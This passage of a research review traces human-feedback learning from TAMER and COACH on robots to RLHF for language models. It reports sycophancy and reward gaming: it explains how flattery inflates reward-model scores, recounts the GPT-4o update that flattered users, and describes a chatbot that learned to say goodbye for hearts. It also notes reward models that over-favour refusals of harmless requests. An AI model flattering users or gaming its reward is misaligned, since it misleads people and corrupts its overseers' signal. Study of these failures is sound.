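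COACH and TAMER respond differently when a teacher starts giving less feedback. The researchers gave a wheeled robot many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, then rewarded it for driving forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still and received one more reward. Under TAMER it then drove off, because the single reward was smaller than the burst TAMER had learned to predict, and the prediction for staying still fell below the one for driving. COACH avoids this because any positive feedback strengthens the action. COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. But one of the researchers did all the training and deliberately used techniques that COACH supports. The researchers cite several of Thomaz and Breazeal's studies as earlier work on how people give feedback, but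 did not test COACH with ordinary teachers.

The advantage reading also predicts that feedback should become rarer as an agent learns, since actions it has already adopted no longer need praise. MacGlashan and colleagues cite Cobot, whose users did give less feedback over time, but acknowledge that tired teachers would produce the same pattern. Sophie's players, by contrast, gave feedback more often as training went on. The two observations are compatible if Sophie kept doing new things that deserved comment. Most sessions also ended around when feedback should have tapered off. Comparing feedback on the same action before and after the agent adopted it would distinguish the advantage reading from fatigue, but neither study did this.

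### Guidance and praise on physical robots

TAMER, policy shaping and COACH all interpret judgements of past actions. In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012) cite Thomaz and Breazeal's observation that people also comment on what an agent is about to do. They had the humanoid robot Nexi announce its next action aloud while it was still carrying out the current one. Teachers used two buttons to judge the current behaviour and two more to judge the announced plan. TAMER learned from both kinds of feedback, so a teacher could criticise a dangerous plan before the robot acted on it.

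The teacher still gives a judgement, and the robot's announcement makes clear which future action that judgement refers to. Nexi learned to face its teacher and keep its distance, and a simulated version learned in under five minutes to follow a person. Knox and colleagues presented this as a proof of concept and had not yet compared training with and without the extra buttons.

Suay (2016) tested Thomaz and Breazeal's original guidance method on a Nao, a small humanoid robot that had to sort magnetic objects into two cups. The task had either 360 or 6,480 possible states, and Suay ran it three times in each condition.

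| Average of three trials | 360 states, feedback only | 360 states, with guidance | 6,480 states, feedback only | 6,480 states, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (minutes) | 18 | 14 | 55 | 31 |
| Actions | 134.7 | 82 | 366.7 | 201 |
| States visited | 22 | 11.3 | 68.7 | 42.7 |

Guidance cut training time by 22% in the smaller version and 44% in the larger one, which supports Suay's conclusion that guidance helps more as the number of states grows. But the evidence is thin. The reduction in actions rose only from 39% to 45%, and the reduction in states visited was smaller in the larger version. The robot also had a less reliable description of the objects in the larger version, so size was not the only difference. Suay did all the teaching, following a fixed routine.

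Later, 31 people, most of them not robotics experts, each used three methods to teach the Nao to clear toy bugs from a table. In one method, the robot asked for help when it was unsure and the teacher chose its action. People got better results with this method than with reward and guidance. Letting people name the right action may therefore be more useful than guidance that only limits the robot's options, at least when there are few actions to choose from.

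Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) returned to positive skew in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, which tested whether people give more positive feedback to a cute robot. Fourteen people judged recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, once with a large-eyed face on the robot's screen and once with a plainer one. They gave an average of 2.65 positive messages for every negative one with the cute face and 1.71 with the plain face, but the difference was not significant (one-tailed p = .061, or about .12 two-tailed). The skew itself is clearer, since even the plain robot received more praise than criticism although it failed in half of the recordings.

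Eggers and colleagues also modified TAMER so that it sometimes turns praise into criticism when a teacher keeps praising poor actions. This helped the agent escape loops in a small simulated world. But the algorithm needs a reward from the environment to identify poor actions, and teachers are most useful where no such reward exists.

Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys twelve families of methods that adjust rewards during learning, one of which is live human feedback. Certain extra rewards provably leave the best policy unchanged, but the classic proof requires the rule behind those rewards to stay fixed. Teachers who change their standards as the agent improves break that condition. Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between the signal's rate of change and the stability of learning as an unresolved problem.

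## Training language models on human preferences

All of these algorithms need a teacher who watches the agent while it learns, which is practical for a task a person can teach in minutes but not for agents that need thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a second model to predict people's judgements and used its predictions to reward the agent. Developers of language models adopted this approach, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

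### How RLHF works

The language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model to give higher scores to the responses people chose. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that score highly.

The usual formula links the scores to the choices. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r_A and r_B, then:

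P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Scores of 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B give 0.57, so the reward model predicts that people will pick A slightly more often. If a person picks A, training raises r_A and lowers r_B in proportion to the prediction error, 1 − 0.57 = 0.43. If the person picks B, the scores move the other way, in proportion to 0.57.

Christiano and colleagues first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, usually taking three to five seconds per pair. The reward model added up its scores over each clip. With 700 comparisons, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their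 own time.

### Where the method came from

The citations link RLHF to Sophie's Kitchen only indirectly. Christiano and colleagues cite the work on TAMER and COACH but nothing by Thomaz or Breazeal. They say that TAMER also learns a reward function, though in much simpler settings, and they trace their basic approach to a separate line of research on learning from preferences. The papers on TAMER and COACH discuss or cite Thomaz and Breazeal's work, so that work is part of the background to RLHF, but there is no sign that its findings shaped the method.

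*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Meta, is less connected to socially guided machine learning. It credits recommender systems, which learn from clicks and likes, and cites neither Thomaz and Breazeal nor TAMER. Two papers' reference lists are not enough to rule out influence elsewhere. The clearest link between the two fields is W. Bradley Knox, who co-created TAMER, worked with Breazeal on the robot Nexi, and later studied the assumptions in RLHF about the people who make the comparisons. Most of the similarities between the fields are better explained by a shared problem than by borrowing.

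### Leniency cancels, but flattery does not

Comparisons handle one form of positive skew well. If a lenient rater added 1 to every score, the two responses above would get 1.8 and 1.5, and the formula would still give 0.57. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to give consistent absolute scores.

Because of this cancellation, comparisons cannot show whether both responses are good or both are bad, so the data don't determine the zero point of the reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows why this matters when an agent can choose how long a task lasts. A robot that receives −1 per step will hurry to the goal. Adding 2 to every reward gives it +1 per step, which makes it avoid the goal for ever, but doesn't change the probability of any choice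 between clips of equal length. This is the positive circuits problem again, now caused by a missing zero point instead of a generous teacher. Christiano and colleagues avoided it by removing episodes of variable length. RLHF for language models usually avoids it too, because it scores each response once and doesn't add up scores over a conversation.

A rater's leniency doesn't cancel out when it applies to only one of the responses. Suppose A deserves a score of 0.8 and B deserves 0.5, but B flatters the rater, which raises the rater's score for it by 0.5. The scores that fit the rater's choices are then 0.8 and 1.0, and the probability that the rater prefers A falls from 0.57 to 0.45. The reward model learns to give flattery a higher score, and the language model then learns to flatter. More raters with the same taste would only make the estimate of that taste more precise.

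### What a comparison cannot tell the learner

Sophie's players wanted to tell the agent what to do next. People who compare a language model's responses cannot do this, because they can only choose between responses the model has already written. If the model never produces the desired behaviour, it will not appear in any pair, so rewards cannot strengthen it.

Two methods from 2026 add written guidance to training. In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Frans, Rush and colleagues (2026) train coding agents, which solve programming tasks over many turns. When a turn fails a criterion, the method inserts a written correction just before it and calculates what the same model would have been likely to write after seeing the correction. It then trains the model to behave that way without the correction. Turns that meet the criteria receive no such training,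 and the model is still trained on ordinary rewards as well.

The researchers tested this on seven criteria for how an agent should write, such as including a table. The figures below are the shares of cases in which the agent met four of the criteria, and the share of programming tasks it solved.

| Criterion | Ordinary rewards only | With written guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Table included | 0.00 | 0.85 |
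| Approval criterion | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Commands criterion | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Further work suggested | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Programming tasks solved | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Guidance helped most on criteria that the untrained agent almost never met. Ordinary rewards worked about as well on two of the other criteria, which the agent often met from the start. Placing the correction before the failed turn also solves Sophie's problem with anticipatory rewards, because the message then applies to the action it is about.

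In *SocraticPO* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a teacher instead gives a language model hints during practice. The model answers a science question, and if the answer is wrong, the teacher diagnoses the mistake and the model tries again. A correct answer after a hint earns a smaller reward than an unaided one. For example, if 40% of first attempts in a batch are correct and each earns a reward of 1, a correct second attempt earns 0.4. Without this reduction, the model could learn to wait for help, since it would still get the full reward. Liu and colleagues found that the best results required both the hints and the reduced reward. This gives one practical answer to Thomaz's question of how much a learner should depend on its teacher.

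Like Thomaz, Liu and colleagues took their idea from the way human tutors support a pupil, but their teacher is an AI model. Frans and colleagues wrote a fixed correction for each of their writing criteria. Neither experiment shows how well the methods would work with the vague or mistaken advice that ordinary people sometimes give.

### Raters who cannot watch the learner respond

The players who taught Sophie changed their tactics as they watched the agent learn. A rater who compares stored responses cannot adjust in this way, because the rater may never see the updated model and cannot tell whether a choice had any effect.

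Developers can still collect new comparisons as the model changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The raters in this test were simulated, so the benefit of continued collection came from judging newer behaviour rather than from human teachers adapting. Their system also selected pairs on which several reward models disagreed. Sophie's gaze showed the teacher where it needed help, whereas this system selected the questions itself. The selection method was crude and made performance worse in some tasks.

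People are not neutral when they judge stored responses. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people changed their judgements when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own views to teach it a norm. Raters may therefore still be teaching, but they cannot use the learner's response to correct their teaching.

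Comparisons can also help when live teachers' standards change. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used recordings of 50 people who had continuously scored agents playing three games. The same person often gave similar behaviour very different scores. The researchers attribute this to rising expectations, though lapses of attention could also explain it. Their method compares scores only within windows of ten consecutive clips, about five seconds, because a person's standard should be fairly stable over that time. Each window gives 45 pairs, and scores that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as ties.

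A reward model trained on these pairs then replaces the person's feedback once the person leaves. When the feedback was good, this model worked better than one trained directly on the scores, and combining the models from all 50 people made the method work across the whole group. But the method treats changes in a person's standards as noise. If COACH's premise is right, some of those changes reflect how much the agent has improved.

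### What people judge when they compare

The standard formula for comparing clips assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people instead compare regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. For a single action, regret is V*(s) − Q*(s,a), where Q* and V* are long-run values for an agent that acts perfectly from then on. This is the advantage with its sign reversed, measured against perfect behaviour. COACH measures advantage against the agent's current behaviour, so only its version predicts that praise fades as the agent improves.

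For example, a van might lose 1 point per step on its way to a destination. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the standard model predicts an even split in people's preferences. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, because the van has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. With these regrets, the formula gives a 98% chance that people prefer the first clip.

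To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of a delivery game and collected 1,812 choices from 50 of them. They measured how badly each model predicted the choices, on a scale where guessing scores 0.69 and lower is better. Summed reward scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, which means the models typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 54% and 57%, respectively. Regret predicted better but still left most of the variation unexplained. The regret model also learned good behaviour from fewer choices. However, the game had no chance events, and the players knew exactly what everything was worth, unlike people who rate essays or advice.

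Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that if people do compare regret, the reward model in much of RLHF learns advantage, which developers then use as reward. This does no harm if the estimate is perfect, because the best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all other actions have a negative advantage. But errors in the estimate can create loops of actions with a positive total reward, which an agent gains by repeating.

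The mistake currently has little practical effect on language models. Developers usually train the model to get the best score for its next response and ignore later turns, which amounts to setting γ to 0, as TAMER does. Choosing the highest-scoring response is then right whether the score is a reward or an advantage. Knox and colleagues argue that treating the score as an advantage justifies ignoring later turns, a choice they say developers had left unexplained. The difference will matter more if developers start adding up scores over whole conversations.

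### Fitting the teacher to the algorithm

Thomaz and Breazeal changed the learner when people didn't teach in the way it was designed for, whereas Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people respond. Using the same kind of delivery game, they tested whether they could bring people's choices closer to either summed reward or regret. They displayed the relevant number beside each clip, taught people to calculate it, or only reworded the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for summed reward and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

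| Change | People per group | Closer to summed reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | 39–43 | Yes (p < .01) | Yes (p < .01) |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes (p < .01) | Yes (p < .01) |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Yes (p < .01) | No |
| Reworded question | 9 | Slightly (p < .05) | Not significantly |

Displaying the number requires knowing the true reward, so it only shows that people can be influenced. Training is more practical, but calculating regret and then learning a new game seems to have exhausted people. Better conformity also did not always produce a better learner. People trained to use summed reward in the same game did use it, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly. The tests also compare individual choices, about 50 per person, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence from groups of nine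 or ten people.

The two approaches overlap, since Sophie's gaze was also meant to change how people taught. But teachers could use the gaze to see what the learner needed, while these instructions explain what the algorithm assumes. Developers can train paid raters this way, but they have much less control over the millions of people who use a chatbot.

### Users as teachers

Users of deployed chatbots can again give live feedback, as Sophie's players did, and some developers train on it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened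 the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The company's tests had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI followed the users' judgment. User ratings contributed to the problem during training and helped hide it during testing. The account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

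Meta's experiment shows the effect of users' feedback more clearly because it varied only the weight given to that feedback. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta AI would put a heart on a message. Users did this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot with different weights on this prediction and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

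| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase raised the share of messages that received a heart from about 0.10% to 0.128%. The chatbot became more cheerful, but it also asked about half as many follow-up questions and sometimes said goodbye for no reason. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users often gave one as they ended a conversation. Many of these users were probably thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation, but the reward model attributed the hearts to the farewell. Cobot had misassigned some of its users' rewards in a similar way.

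The reward model also counted every message without a heart as a negative example, although a missing heart doesn't necessarily mean the user disliked the message. As a result, it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, which people rarely reward. Han and colleagues used a separate safety reward to counter this.

In their follow-up messages, chatbot users criticize more often than they praise, whereas players in Sophie's Kitchen sent mostly positive rewards. For *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from real chatbot conversations. About 82% expressed no clear judgement, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Sophie's players had agreed to train a pupil and had no other way to communicate with it. A chatbot user who gets a good answer can leave or ask something else, while one who gets a bad answer has a reason to complain.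 Whether feedback skews positive therefore seems to depend heavily on the setting and on how people give it.

A complaint doesn't always mean the answer was bad. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* examines poorly written prompts and refusals as other possible causes. Peng and colleagues found that users complained about some correct refusals, and fixed the labels on 572 such examples out of roughly 186,000 in the training data. These corrections raised their smaller reward model's accuracy at favoring proper refusals when requests were sensitive from 28.5% to 90.4%. They also lowered its accuracy at favoring helpful answers when requests were harmless from 97.0% to 72.0%, so it more often favored refusals when it shouldn't have.

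Ordinary conversations proved a useful source of training data. The larger of Peng and colleagues' two models scored 69.7% on a hard test of whether reward models can ignore superficial style, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model they tested. On a more general benchmark, it did worse than most of the conventional models. With the same amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users produced a better model, which suggests that variety among teachers helps.

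To train these models, the researchers reduced each user's reaction to one of four levels of satisfaction. A user who points out an error often says what the answer should have been, which is guidance. The four-level label omits this guidance, much as Sophie's original algorithm ignored the object a player had clicked on.
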